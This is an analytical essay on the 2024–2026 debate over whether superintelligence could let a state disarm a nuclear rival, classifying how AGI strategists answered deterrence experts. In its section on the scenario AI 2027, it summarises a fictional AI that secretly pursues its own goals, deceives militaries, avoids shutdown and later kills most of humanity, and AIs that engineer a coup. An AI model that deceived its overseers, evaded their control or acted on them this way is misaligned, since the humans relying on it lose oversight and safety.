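# How AGI strategists responded to nuclear experts' objections, 2024 to 2026

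## Nuclear retaliation, superintelligence and how the replies are classified

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at most cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them at nearly all of it. Since 2024, several writers, here called AGI strategists, have proposed how states and laboratories should handle a race to build such systems. Some hold that the winner would or might be able to disarm a nuclear-armed rival. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), a book-length manuscript he released after leaving OpenAI, Leopold Aschenbrenner judged it likely that superintelligence would let a state destroy an adversary's nuclear deterrent pre-emptively.

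The winner of the AGI race will be rich and well armed, but it will still have to bargain with the other nuclear powers unless AI disarms their nuclear arsenals. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, the academics Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2025) call nuclear deterrence, not AGI itself, the most important element of the race.

Writers on deterrence, arms control and foreign policy have disputed the claim that superintelligence could let a state disarm a nuclear rival. They object that submarines are hard to find, arsenals are redundant, nobody can rehearse a first strike, and rivals adapt. This section gives the nuclear theory and dates needed to follow the strategists' replies, and defines the labels used to classify them.

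### Why a second strike protects the weaker side

Large and Small are two hypothetical states. Large has ten times the economy of Small and an army that could occupy Small within a month. If no nuclear weapons are involved, Large can demand a border province and Small will probably hand it over.

If Small has 100 nuclear warheads, Large can still send in the army, but Small may respond by destroying Large's cities, so Large has to consider destroying the warheads first. Destroying 95 of them would be a triumph by ordinary military standards, but Large could still lose five cities to the remaining warheads for the sake of one province. Both governments know that the demand isn't worth making unless Large is confident of destroying very nearly all 100.

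Small's protection is its second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. When both sides have this capability, each can destroy the other even after being struck first, which is called mutual assured destruction (MAD). Small does not need as many warheads as Large. Air University's *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory* cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that deterrence comes from having enough weapons to destroy the other side's cities, regardless of how many the other side has. If Large builds another thousand warheads, Small's five surviving warheads are as dangerous as before.

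The protection has limits. If Large demands fishing rights instead of a province, it may well not believe Small's nuclear threat, because carrying it out would invite Small's own destruction. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, that contests between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more and will run the higher risk of escalation. A weaker state's threat is most believable when its territory or regime is at stake. He gave the example of the United States and Russia. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet there are firm limits to what Washington can make Moscow do on matters Moscow cares about.

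Large's caution depends on what its generals believe. If they come to think they can eliminate all 100 warheads, they will lose that caution, even if they are wrong. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, argues more generally that a state which expects to prevent retaliation may feel emboldened to take risks, and it sees this dynamic in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

### What an attacker would have to defeat

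The US nuclear triad consists of land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles, missiles on nuclear-powered submarines, and bombers. The land-based missiles sit in silos, which are hard to destroy but can't move. Submarines survive by hiding, and bombers can take off before incoming missiles arrive. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China put some of their missiles on large trucks that drive between hiding places. According to Winter-Levy, doing this on American roads was never politically viable.

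A counterforce strike is an attack on these weapons, meant to prevent or limit retaliation. Large's example, a strike that destroys 95 out of 100 weapons, only limits it, because five cities are still exposed. The disarming claim usually requires a strike that destroys every weapon, which nuclear strategists call a "splendid first strike".

Nuclear launchers depend on command and control, the sensors, communications and procedures by which leaders detect an attack and order a launch. Lieutenant General John Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, divides this work into force management, planning, monitoring of the situation, decision-making and the direction of forces. The United States uses more than 150 systems for it, including infrared satellites that detect the heat of missile launches, ground radars, fixed and mobile command posts, and radio links to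 crews in the field. A state that doubts whether its weapons or leaders would survive an attack can adopt launch on warning, which means firing its missiles when sensors report an attack, before any incoming missile has landed. This policy makes a first strike against that state less likely to succeed, but it also makes a false alarm far more dangerous.

Nikita Lalwani, Winter-Levy's co-author, told 80,000 Hours that an attacker has broadly three ways to defeat a second strike. It can destroy the arsenal, cut the command system so that no order goes out, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever survives. An attacker could also combine them, since defences that would fail against a full Russian salvo might stop the few missiles left after a first strike. An essay on an AI forum, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, adds a route that involves no strike. A state with a large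 AI lead could extract a series of concessions, each too small to justify nuclear war, and use AI-driven persuasion to keep the other side's leaders from retaliating.

AGI strategists use "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. Govind Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* defines it as the ability to incapacitate every other state's nuclear arsenal at the same moment without suffering unacceptable damage in return. This definition is easier to argue about than "impose its will", but it assumes that a state able to disarm all others could also make them obey. Winter-Levy rightly complains that the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" combines several different things. A state might be able to destroy a rival's missiles but be unwilling to launch the strike, or unable to control the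 country afterwards. An argument that AI could find every submarine bears only on the ability to destroy the missiles.

### The texts and critiques in order

The order of publication matters because no author can reply to a critique that nobody has written yet.

- 4 June 2024: Aschenbrenner releases *Situational Awareness*.
- 15 July 2024: Deogin (2024), in *Against Aschenbrenner*, attacks the manuscript for promoting a narrative of national security that makes a dangerous race more likely.
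- 2 August 2024: Trent Kannegieter (2024), writing in *Lawfare*, questions the assumptions behind its forecast that AGI could arrive as soon as 2027.
- March 2025: Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang publish "Superintelligence Strategy", which proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.
- 26 March 2025: Goldstein and Salib doubt Aschenbrenner's claim that AI could find and disable an enemy's nuclear weapons.
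- August 2025: Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025), in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, a version of their essay for *Foreign Affairs*, name Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang and argue that deterrence should hold.
- September 2025: RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on what competition over AGI, above all between the United States and China, could do to stability.
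- March 2026: Horowitz (2026), in the *Texas National Security Review*, examines gaps between how well AI works and how far states trust it.
- 10 March 2026: 80,000 Hours (2026), in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, gives the two critics' case at length.
- April 2026: Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) disputes the old idea that a superior arsenal lets a state coerce its rivals.
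- 25 June 2026: Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues on the strategists' side that a large AI lead could undo MAD.
- September 2026: Daryl Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns about AI inside the systems that nuclear powers use to decide on a launch.

The two critiques from the summer of 2024 mainly concerned other parts of Aschenbrenner's argument. The first entry above to discuss his nuclear claim in detail is Goldstein and Salib's, which came almost ten months after his manuscript. "Superintelligence Strategy" had come out only weeks earlier, and they do not mention it. The first entry to refer to it explicitly is Winter-Levy and Lalwani's, from August.

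### Who counts as a nuclear expert

Strictly defined, a nuclear expert is someone who works on nuclear forces, deterrence or arms control. Kimball, of the Arms Control Association, qualifies, but most of the people who brought the objection to the strategists do not. Lalwani is a lawyer who handled technology competition with China at the White House and before that advised the office running the CHIPS semiconductor subsidy programme. Winter-Levy works on the intersection of national security and AI. Goldstein is a philosopher and Salib a law professor, and they close their article by asking military and AI experts for analyses "far more sophisticated" than their own. These four published in *Foreign Affairs* and *Lawfare*, which cover foreign policy and national security law respectively.

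Winter-Levy and Lalwani bring specialists' work to a new audience. In the interview and the *Foreign Affairs* essay, they draw on Tom Stefanick for submarines, Thomas MacDonald for mobile launchers, Laura Grego for missile defence and James Acton for command and control. A strategist who finds a flaw in the essay has therefore not necessarily found one in Stefanick's work.

The specialists often write about a different danger. Kimball's article is about leaders who trust a machine's advice too readily and commanders who have too little time to think. Its argument is compatible with the belief that a superintelligence could disarm China, so articles like this belong in the chronology but are not objections to the strategists. Edward Geist of RAND addresses the disputed point more directly. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts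 him with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang because he expects AI to improve deception as well as detection, which would make a disarming strike less reliable.

Nuclear scholars also disagree among themselves. In 2006 Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two prominent scholars, warned that the age of MAD was ending, and American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* describes them renewing the warning seventeen years later. AI strategists did not prompt either warning. The Stimson Center report responds to a belief in nuclear superiority that keeps returning among people who know the subject well. It calls the theory behind that belief incoherent and the evidence selective. Air University cites a reassessment of the data by a scholar named Logan, who found that superiority was not a significant factor in how crises ended. Claims about what "the nuclear experts say" therefore warrant some distrust,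 though the objections to a disarming strike have wide support in the field.

Both sides have gaps in their expertise. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes deterrence theory as the richest body of thought in strategic studies, but few AGI strategists come from that field. Winter-Levy acknowledges that nuclear specialists are not necessarily up to date on the latest AI. A reader who commented on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* was more critical, writing that plenty of national security people will agree that AGI is a big deal but refuse to consider what happens if it lets a country automate its industry and grow exponentially.

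### Six labels for a response

Each label describes what an author did with an objection. None of them says who was right.

- Anticipated: the original text already met the point. Touching on the topic isn't enough. Aschenbrenner discussed submarines in 2024 and proposed better sensors as the way to find them, which is some answer to "submarines are hard to find" and no answer to "rivals will build decoys".
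- Conceded: the author accepts the objection and says so. A concession can cover part of an objection and leave the rest standing.
- Narrowed: a later text by the same author claims less and names no critic. "Would" may turn into "could", or a claim about all nuclear powers into a claim about small ones. Criticism may have caused the change, but so may an editor or the author's own second thoughts, and the new wording alone cannot settle which.
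- Answered: the author gives a reasoned reply to the objection. The reply may be a poor one.
- Restated: the author repeats the claim after the objection has appeared and does not engage with it.
- No reply found: a search up to a stated date turned up nothing.

An original text can only anticipate objections. To concede, narrow, answer or restate, an author has to publish or say something later, and some never return to the subject. Each reply is attributed to the person who made it. Pimpale's June 2026 article defends a position close to Aschenbrenner's, but it counts as Pimpale's answer, and Aschenbrenner may not have read it.

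An objection given the last label, "no reply found", may still have a good answer. The author may not have had time to write one, or may have left the debate for other work. He may not have seen the critique, which is quite possible when one side publishes in *Foreign Affairs* and the other on AI forums. If the critique didn't name him, he may have seen no particular reason to reply. He may also have answered in a private briefing or a talk that nobody transcribed. Some authors may have refused to reply, but recording a refusal requires evidence that the author knew of the objection and declined to take it up.

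## The claim that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power

Three texts published between June 2024 and April 2025 discuss whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. Aschenbrenner thinks it likely, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think it might happen. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story in which officials worry about it and AIs exploit that worry, but no state launches a disarming strike.

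### Aschenbrenner's argument from a technology lead

Aschenbrenner begins by imagining superintelligence as billions of automated scientists, engineers and technicians, each much smarter than the smartest human, working day and night. He thinks a state that put them to work on weapons would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. If the twentieth century had moved at that speed, he argues, an army would have gone from horses and rifles to tanks in a couple of years. Supersonic fighters, nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles would have followed a couple of years later, and stealth and precision weapons a couple of years after that.

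Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to show how much a technology lead matters in war. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. The Iraqis had also had plenty of time to dig in, and an attacker normally needs three to five times as many soldiers to dislodge an entrenched defender. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided munitions, early stealth, sensors and tank sights.

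These two parts of the argument fit together, although he doesn't spell out the arithmetic. A century of progress in under a decade is more than ten years of progress per calendar year. At that pace, a rival two years behind on superintelligence would be more than 20 years behind on weapons, roughly as far behind as Iraq was. His claim that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's therefore depends only on that pace of progress and the comparison with Iraq.

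Aschenbrenner grants in one sentence that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction could slow progress, and replies that a decisive advantage doesn't require godlike advances. This is a fair reply to worries about the limits of physics, since the coalition's tank sights in the Gulf War were nowhere near those limits. It is much weaker on friction, because somebody still has to mass-produce, test and deploy the new weapons. He answers that robots will do all the physical work, and he then expects growth of tens of percent a year and factories that turn out millions of interceptors and billions of drones. But he allows up to a decade for the leader's economy to dwarf its rivals', while counting on a lead of only a couple of years.

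A more obvious weakness of the comparison with Iraq is that Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition could leave many Iraqi soldiers and tanks untouched and still win easily, but an attacker that misses a few nuclear missiles may lose several cities. Aschenbrenner therefore makes a separate argument about nuclear forces.

### His routes to a disarmed rival

In that passage he introduces the disarming claim with the words "it seems likely", and suggests several ways of doing it.

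- Better sensor networks and better analysis could locate even the quietest submarines now in service, and mobile missile launchers too.
- Millions or billions of drones the size of a mouse could slip behind enemy lines, find the nuclear forces, and sabotage and "decapitate" them. In nuclear strategy, decapitation usually means killing or cutting off the people who can order a launch.
- Better sensors and targeting could improve missile defence, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile on the other side.
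- Scientific discoveries that nobody can yet foresee might offer something else entirely. His example is a way to deactivate all the nuclear weapons remotely.

The argument is strongest if these methods work together, because then no single technology has to be perfect. Together they cover all three ways of defeating a second strike that Lalwani listed. Suppose Large's sensors and drones deal with 95 of Small's 100 warheads. That would not be enough on its own, but the interceptors would then have to stop only five warheads, and Large could fire thousands of interceptors at each. Large's technology would also be decades newer than the sensors and interceptors that Small's weapons were designed to survive.

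Aschenbrenner gives little evidence for the individual methods. For missile defence he cites one real event, an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which the defenders reportedly stopped 99%. The remaining three did little harm with conventional warheads, but could have destroyed three cities with nuclear ones. He gives no figures for the sensors or the drones. He doesn't say how far away a sensor could detect a submarine, or how a mouse-sized drone would cross a continent and get into a missile silo. He would presumably reply that the billion superintelligent scientists would work this out. That may be right, but then his "likely" rests almost entirely on his general argument about the pace of research.

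He also drops his hedging in the next paragraph, where he writes that it would "simply be no contest" and that a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance. His text can therefore be quoted to show that he is either certain or cautious.

Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead of only a few months could be decisive if the intelligence explosion is fast enough, because those months might separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones. There would be no time to build robot factories, so he tentatively suggests hacking that shuts down the enemy's military, smaller drone swarms that threaten to kill every opposing leader and their families, and engineered diseases for which the attacker withholds the cure. Apart from the hacking, these methods would coerce a nuclear power without disabling its missiles. A government threatened with assassination by drone could still order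 a launch, and might be more inclined to do so.

Aschenbrenner wants Washington to offer China a deal, not launch a disarming strike, once it is clear that the United States will win. China would get a guarantee of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return would accept safety norms and a ban on proliferation. The ability to disarm China would be leverage in that negotiation, so much would depend on whether Beijing believed in it. The leverage might be temporary. He compares the leader's position to the start of the atomic era, and the American monopoly on the bomb lasted about four years, according to TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*.

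He expects a very dangerous period before any deal. States that are behind would have a strong incentive to disable the leader's computing clusters before it can build impenetrable missile defences or drone swarms, and he calls the early incentives for first strikes "tremendous". He thus anticipates the critics' point that a nuclear power won't wait while a rival prepares to disarm it. He doesn't explain how the leader would get through that period without losing cities, beyond saying that a two-year lead would be safer than a two-month one.

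Two other passages limit the claim. Aschenbrenner expects China to steal the key algorithms unless American laboratories become much more secure. If that happened, nobody would have the lead that the disarming argument depends on. He also speculates that superintelligence could produce new kinds of nuclear weapons, arsenals many times larger, and undetectable delivery systems. He mentions this as a proliferation danger, but a state with thousands of undetectable delivery systems would also be much harder to disarm. He doesn't consider what happens if the state that is behind gets them before the leader is ready to strike.

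### "Superintelligence Strategy" and its two kinds of dominance

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang discuss the same possibility under the heading of "superweapons", their term for AI-driven breakthroughs that could give one state a decisive advantage. They distinguish two levels of advantage. The lower is subnuclear dominance, in which a state can project power widely and subdue its adversaries but nuclear deterrence still works. The higher is a strategic monopoly, in which the nuclear balance collapses and rivals are at that state's mercy.

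If the hypothetical state Large had subnuclear dominance over Small, it might be able to shut down Small's power grid, water supply and banks in an afternoon. It would still hesitate to march on Small's capital, because Small would have its 100 warheads. If Large had a strategic monopoly, those warheads would no longer protect Small, and Large could march.

The paper's examples of subnuclear superweapons are a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a state's critical infrastructure, exotic devices that produce electromagnetic pulses, and next-generation drones. Its examples of technologies that could overturn nuclear deterrence overlap heavily with Aschenbrenner's. They include a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can't hide, AI that pinpoints every hardened mobile launcher, and a missile defence system that leaves the enemy unable to strike back. The paper also describes a "fog of war machine",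 which would generate elaborate deceptions to keep the other side from knowing what is happening, and allows for "unknown unknowns".

Their wording is more cautious than his. They write that superweapons "might" erode mutual assured destruction, that AIs "might" be able to pinpoint the launchers, and that a strategic monopoly "could" establish one state's complete control, but they never call any of this likely. The caution looks deliberate, because in the same chapter they call losing control "highly likely and the default" if people start a full-throttle intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors. They are much more confident that a state racing for a strategic monopoly would lose control of its AI than that it would get the monopoly.

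A common complaint about AGI strategists is that they equate overwhelming military superiority with nuclear disarmament. By distinguishing the two levels, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang allow for a world in which AI transforms conventional war and cyberwar while nuclear deterrence holds, so the label "anticipated" fits this complaint. It doesn't fit Winter-Levy's related complaint that a state able to destroy a rival's missiles might be unwilling to try, because Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang define a strategic monopoly by its result and say little about the decision to strike.

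They support the stronger level mostly with a mechanism for speed and a historical comparison. For the mechanism, they imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. That rate is close to Aschenbrenner's, but he describes a century of progress in military technology in a decade, while they describe progress in AI. Better AI would presumably help to design a submarine detector, but somebody would still have to install it across an ocean.

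They suggest that the only state with superintelligence could overwhelm its rivals as the Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. The Aztecs, like the Iraqis, had no way to destroy the attacker's cities, so the comparison supports the claim of subnuclear dominance better than the claim of a strategic monopoly. Superior technology alone didn't win the conquest, either. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out in a footnote on another subject that Cortés razed the Aztec capital with armies made up mostly of native allies.

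The paper's passages on missile defence are also in tension. It lists an anti-missile system as a possible superweapon, but a few pages later it uses the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Cold War programme to intercept incoming nuclear missiles, to show how hard it is to shift the balance from offence to defence. That programme failed to produce an impermeable defence despite heavy investment. The two passages are compatible if superintelligence can solve problems that engineers in the 1980s could not, but the paper doesn't argue that it can.

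"Superintelligence Strategy" relies on the claim less than Aschenbrenner does. MAIM, the sabotage regime it describes, depends on governments fearing a strategic monopoly, and a leader who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of losing his deterrent may act on it. As precedents, the paper cites Bertrand Russell, who proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States, which seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither Russell nor the American officials needed to be sure that the rival would become unbeatable. A critic who shows that submarines will probably stay hard to detect has therefore answered Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence would likely be able to disarm a nuclear power, but not necessarily the paper's weaker claim that it might.

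### Nuclear weapons in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In October 2027 the story splits into two endings, one in which the Americans race on and one in which they slow down. *AI 2027* calls itself a forecast but says that much of it is guesswork, so a weapon's inclusion in the story means only that it seemed plausible enough to write down.

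AI 2027 raises nuclear deterrence in August 2027, when AIs already dominate AI research. American defence officials ask what happens if AI undermines nuclear deterrence, and whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent blind and defenceless against cyberattack. Diplomats ask whether the United States and China could avoid nuclear war if AI threatened to overturn deterrence. Nobody in the story answers these questions. At that point the Chinese company DeepCent is two months behind its American rival, OpenBrain.

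In the race ending, the fear of being disarmed does more damage than any attempt to disarm. In 2028, OpenBrain's system Agent-5, which is secretly pursuing its own goals, persuades the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons and prepare a nuclear first strike. In Beijing, the Chinese AIs make the same argument about America. Both governments respond by speeding up their military buildups, and the American generals put aside their discomfort at taking humans out of the loop.

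A footnote to this episode contains the most concrete disarming mechanism in any of the three texts. Undersea drones would find enemy nuclear submarines on their own, follow them, and wait until they could all attack at once. The footnote gives a rough guess that this might take a few thousand drones. They would have to attack together because sinking the submarines one at a time would alert the remaining crews that a war had started. However, the drones appear in a list described as ideas, and nobody in the story uses them this way.

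In *AI 2027*, both countries have new interceptors by 2029, but they also have new missiles that are harder to intercept. This small detail anticipates the objection that rivals adapt, at least for missile defence, whereas Aschenbrenner's nuclear passage never shows a rival adapting. *AI 2027* describes no similar adaptation for submarines, such as quieter boats or decoys to mislead the drones.

In the race ending, nuclear weapons at first help deter Agent-5. In late 2027 it avoids risky moves because humans still lead in physical capabilities and could stop it, perhaps permanently, with nuclear weapons or other means. It gets around this by making itself trusted and useful. The two countries' AIs later negotiate a sham peace, and in 2030 the AI that succeeds them kills almost all of humanity with biological weapons. Drones then hunt down the survivors, including sailors on submarines, who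 by then have no government left to defend.

In the slowdown ending, China comes to fear that America will build an insurmountable lead, and considers going to war if it can't get a mutual slowdown. The scenario cites "Superintelligence Strategy" for the argument that the dynamics of mutual assured destruction apply to some extent to AGI. In February 2028 an AI adviser tells the President that by racing hard the United States could eventually crush China militarily or destroy it from within. It warns that China might see this coming and go to war, possibly nuclear war. The President chooses to race anyway, hoping that China won't fight or that a deal can be made before a war turns nuclear.

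In *AI 2027*, the United States and China sign a treaty instead of going to war. Around 2030 the Chinese government falls in a bloodless coup that American and Chinese superintelligences have been planning for years. China's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress the protests. The story doesn't mention China's nuclear arsenal during the coup, and it is hard to see how the arsenal would have helped, since the government had no foreign attack to retaliate against. *AI 2027* therefore depicts a nuclear power losing to AI it has let into its own institutions. Proving that submarines will stay hidden would not rule out this kind of defeat.

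### Later statements

Aschenbrenner published before any of his critics, and *AI 2027* appeared only eight days after Goldstein and Salib's article, so neither text can count as a reply to the detailed nuclear objections. Any reply would have to come from later statements by the same writers.

A general web search on 4 December 2026 found no later statement by Aschenbrenner on nuclear retaliation. It found two sources that might contain one from the *AI 2027* team: an interview in which Kokotajlo discusses the scenario with 80,000 Hours, and the team's 2026 follow-up, "AI 2040: Plan A". A single general search is not enough to support the label "no reply found", so both Aschenbrenner and the *AI 2027* team remain unclassified.

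Plan A does change what the team recommends. According to a forum post titled *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan has the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of cautious work. If the ban held, neither country would be likely to gain a large lead, so it would matter less whether such a lead would let one disarm the other. But *AI 2027* was a forecast rather than a recommendation, and the team can propose a treaty without withdrawing it. The team's position would count as "narrowed" only if the team claimed less than before about what a large lead in AI could do to a nuclear arsenal.

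## The case that nuclear retaliation would survive

Critics of the disarming claim argue that a state with a working nuclear arsenal can refuse most of what a richer and better-armed rival wants, however far ahead the rival is in AI. They also argue that arsenals will probably keep working. AGI strategists mostly accept the first argument and mainly dispute the second, which most of the critics hedge a good deal.

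### What a surviving arsenal protects

Winter-Levy and Lalwani make both arguments most fully in their *Foreign Affairs* essay, "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?", and their interview with 80,000 Hours. They argue that, because of the balance of nerves, one nuclear power can extort from another only concessions that don't threaten the target's territory or regime.

Winter-Levy gave the example of North Korea in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its economic power, he said, but they still have little ability to make it do things it doesn't want to do. If AGI made the two allies ten times richer, they would have about ten thousand times its economic power, but it is hard to see why North Korea would then give in.

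North Korea is an imperfect example because it was hard to coerce even before its first nuclear test in 2006, so its nuclear weapons can't fully explain why it still is. The strategists also don't claim that wealth alone would defeat a nuclear power. Aschenbrenner expects the leader to use its wealth and research to develop a way to disarm its rival, and North Korea only shows what happens if nobody does.

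Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, asked about a leader that works around the arsenals with economic pressure, information campaigns and cyberattacks. Winter-Levy accepted that new technologies might make this possible. But states have already tried sanctions, propaganda and hacking on nuclear-armed opponents, with results he called "extremely mixed, to put it very generously". That record is good evidence about the tools states have now, but weaker evidence about the coup in *AI 2027*, in which superintelligences spend years preparing the fall of the Chinese government, because no state has ever had tools like that.

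### What the winner could still take

A state can do a great deal without provoking nuclear retaliation. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the existence of the United States and Washington could not credibly threaten nuclear war over it. They describe a convention under which nuclear powers neither use nor threaten nuclear weapons in proxy wars, so the side with the better conventional forces can generally expect to win. Russia's repeated nuclear threats over Ukraine fit this convention badly, though it has not carried any of them out.

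Suppose Large wins the AGI race and Small keeps its 100 warheads. Large still can't march on Small's capital. But it can arm one side in a civil war next door, win within weeks using autonomous drones, and then do the same in the next country. Small's government is unlikely to launch nuclear missiles over either war. Goldstein and Salib expect wars of this kind to become more common, since the AGI leader could start them with impunity. All-out nuclear war might not become more likely, provided the AGI leader stayed out of countries whose arsenals remained intact. If the United States lost the race, it could probably still deter an invasion of its own territory but not Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Goldstein and Salib write that it would lose "the power to police the globe".

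That is a large gain for a government deciding whether to race. It is close to what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call subnuclear dominance, so these critics and "Superintelligence Strategy" agree about much of what would happen if deterrence held. Winter-Levy's ceiling would hold too, but avoiding invasion may be little comfort to a state that loses its allies and then its neighbours.

### Goldstein and Salib's dilemma

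The argument about proxy wars belongs to one half of a dilemma. If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world. If it doesn't, the race gravely endangers everybody, whoever wins.

Goldstein and Salib argue that governments that think their deterrent is failing will first take desperate measures to save it, such as setting their arsenals to fire automatically, which would make an accidental or rogue launch much more likely. In their view, if those measures fail, fear of retaliation will no longer keep the peace, and the one remaining nuclear power could demand tribute from other countries or annex them.

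The dilemma is a good answer to the slogan that whoever wins the AGI race will rule the world, but it is a weaker argument against racing. The period in which deterrence is failing may well be dangerous for everybody, but afterwards the winner collects tribute from the losers, so each government still has a strong reason to want to win. All of them might be better off if nobody raced, but none would gain by dropping out alone. Goldstein and Salib don't claim otherwise. They conclude that governments badly need to find out which half of the dilemma they are in. Aschenbrenner, who also expects a perilous transition, would accept much of the dangerous half.

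The dilemma also leaves out a mixed case. AI might neutralize a small arsenal but not a large one. North Korea would then lose its protection while Russia kept its own, and the winner would rule only part of the world.

### Why the critics expect arsenals to survive

Winter-Levy argues more generally that the contest favours the defender. The attacker has to deal with submarines, trucks and silos at once, without a rehearsal, while the defender needs only a few weapons to get through. The defender also doesn't need AI as good as the attacker's, because it can protect its weapons with netting, decoys and faster trucks, which are not advanced technology. He also told 80,000 Hours that nuclear powers have been responding to each other's new technology for 80 years, and he sees no reason for them to stop.

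Goldstein and Salib add that nuclear weapons are crude. The first ones contained no computing equipment, and missiles can still work with technology that engineers of the 1950s would recognise. The weapons aren't networked, so even brilliant AI hackers couldn't hack them directly. Goldstein and Salib think the most common mistake in debates about AI is to underrate it. The second most common, which they evidently suspect Aschenbrenner of making, is to imagine an AI so godlike that no task could be too hard for it.

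Iskander Rehman, a defence analyst who did the research for his Modern War Institute essay while at RAND, thinks AI could help the side hiding its weapons as much as the side looking for them. For example, it could splice fake images into a satellite feed or run underwater drones that imitate the sound of a missile submarine. He expects the advantage to swing back and forth, as it has between Russian and Ukrainian forces using decoys against each other, and he thinks any decisive lead may be brief and hard to recognise at the time. He thinks AI will probably "accelerate and distort" deterrence without abolishing it.

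The most general argument is that enemies in war learn to be unpredictable, as Weisiger (2025), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, points out in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random among several options so that the opponent can't predict the choice. If Small rolls dice every night to decide where to park its missile trucks, even the cleverest analyst can't deduce where they are, so Large has to see them. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks intelligence alone would be enough. It is much weaker against Aschenbrenner's sensor networks and billions of drones, which are supposed to let Large watch every parking place at once.

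Weisiger is also the most confident of the critics. He finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting a disarming strike. But he is describing a world where nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop. Aschenbrenner disputes that this would still be true after AGI.

### Advantages that states did not use

Even if Large finds all 100 warheads, Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that it would strike, or that a strike would get it everything it wanted. They cite the American nuclear monopoly after 1945. For a few years the United States could have bombed the Soviet Union without fear of nuclear retaliation, but did not. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that American leaders thought the public would not tolerate a pre-emptive nuclear attack. They also didn't want another war, or to look like the aggressor in one.

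This is a single, ambiguous case. The American arsenal was small in those years and the Soviet army in Europe was large, so some of the restraint may have been ordinary prudence. A more serious problem is that Harry Truman's conduct in 1948 would do little to reassure Beijing if it came to believe that the United States would soon be able to disarm it. Governments that build missile submarines do not trust their enemies to hold back on ethical grounds.

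The other precedents concern whether a stronger state can make others obey. The United States had overwhelming technological superiority over its enemies in Vietnam and over the Taliban, but it lost both wars after years of trying to impose its preferences. Weisiger makes the same point with Afghanistan and Iraq. He adds that nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons, so even a state with a nuclear monopoly might not get its way in everyday disputes. He also expects AGI to make occupation harder in one respect, because people who suspect they are receiving propaganda from an enemy machine may resist more stubbornly.

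These are good reasons to doubt that a disarmed Russia would obey. But in Afghanistan and Iraq, Washington was trying to install its preferred form of government, which is about the hardest thing a victor can attempt. A state that only wanted its rival to shut down some AI laboratories would be asking for much less, and it could threaten nuclear strikes against a rival that could not retaliate.

### The dangers of a deterrent that holds

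Winter-Levy and Lalwani don't think a surviving deterrent makes the world safe. A government that merely believes a rival's AI can find its missiles may build more warheads, order its launch trucks to drive faster, and let crews fire on their own authority so that the enemy has fewer radio messages to intercept. These measures protect the deterrent but make an accidental launch more likely. Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry especially about states with less money and less experience handling nuclear weapons, such as India and Pakistan.

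Winter-Levy and Lalwani want officials to be careful about describing AI as a decisive wonder weapon, in case rival governments believe them and start an arms race. Rehman gives much the same advice. If they are right, the strategists' texts could do harm even if AI never becomes able to find submarines. But the advice is hard to accept for anyone who expects AI to become such a weapon, because they will want to tell governments early.

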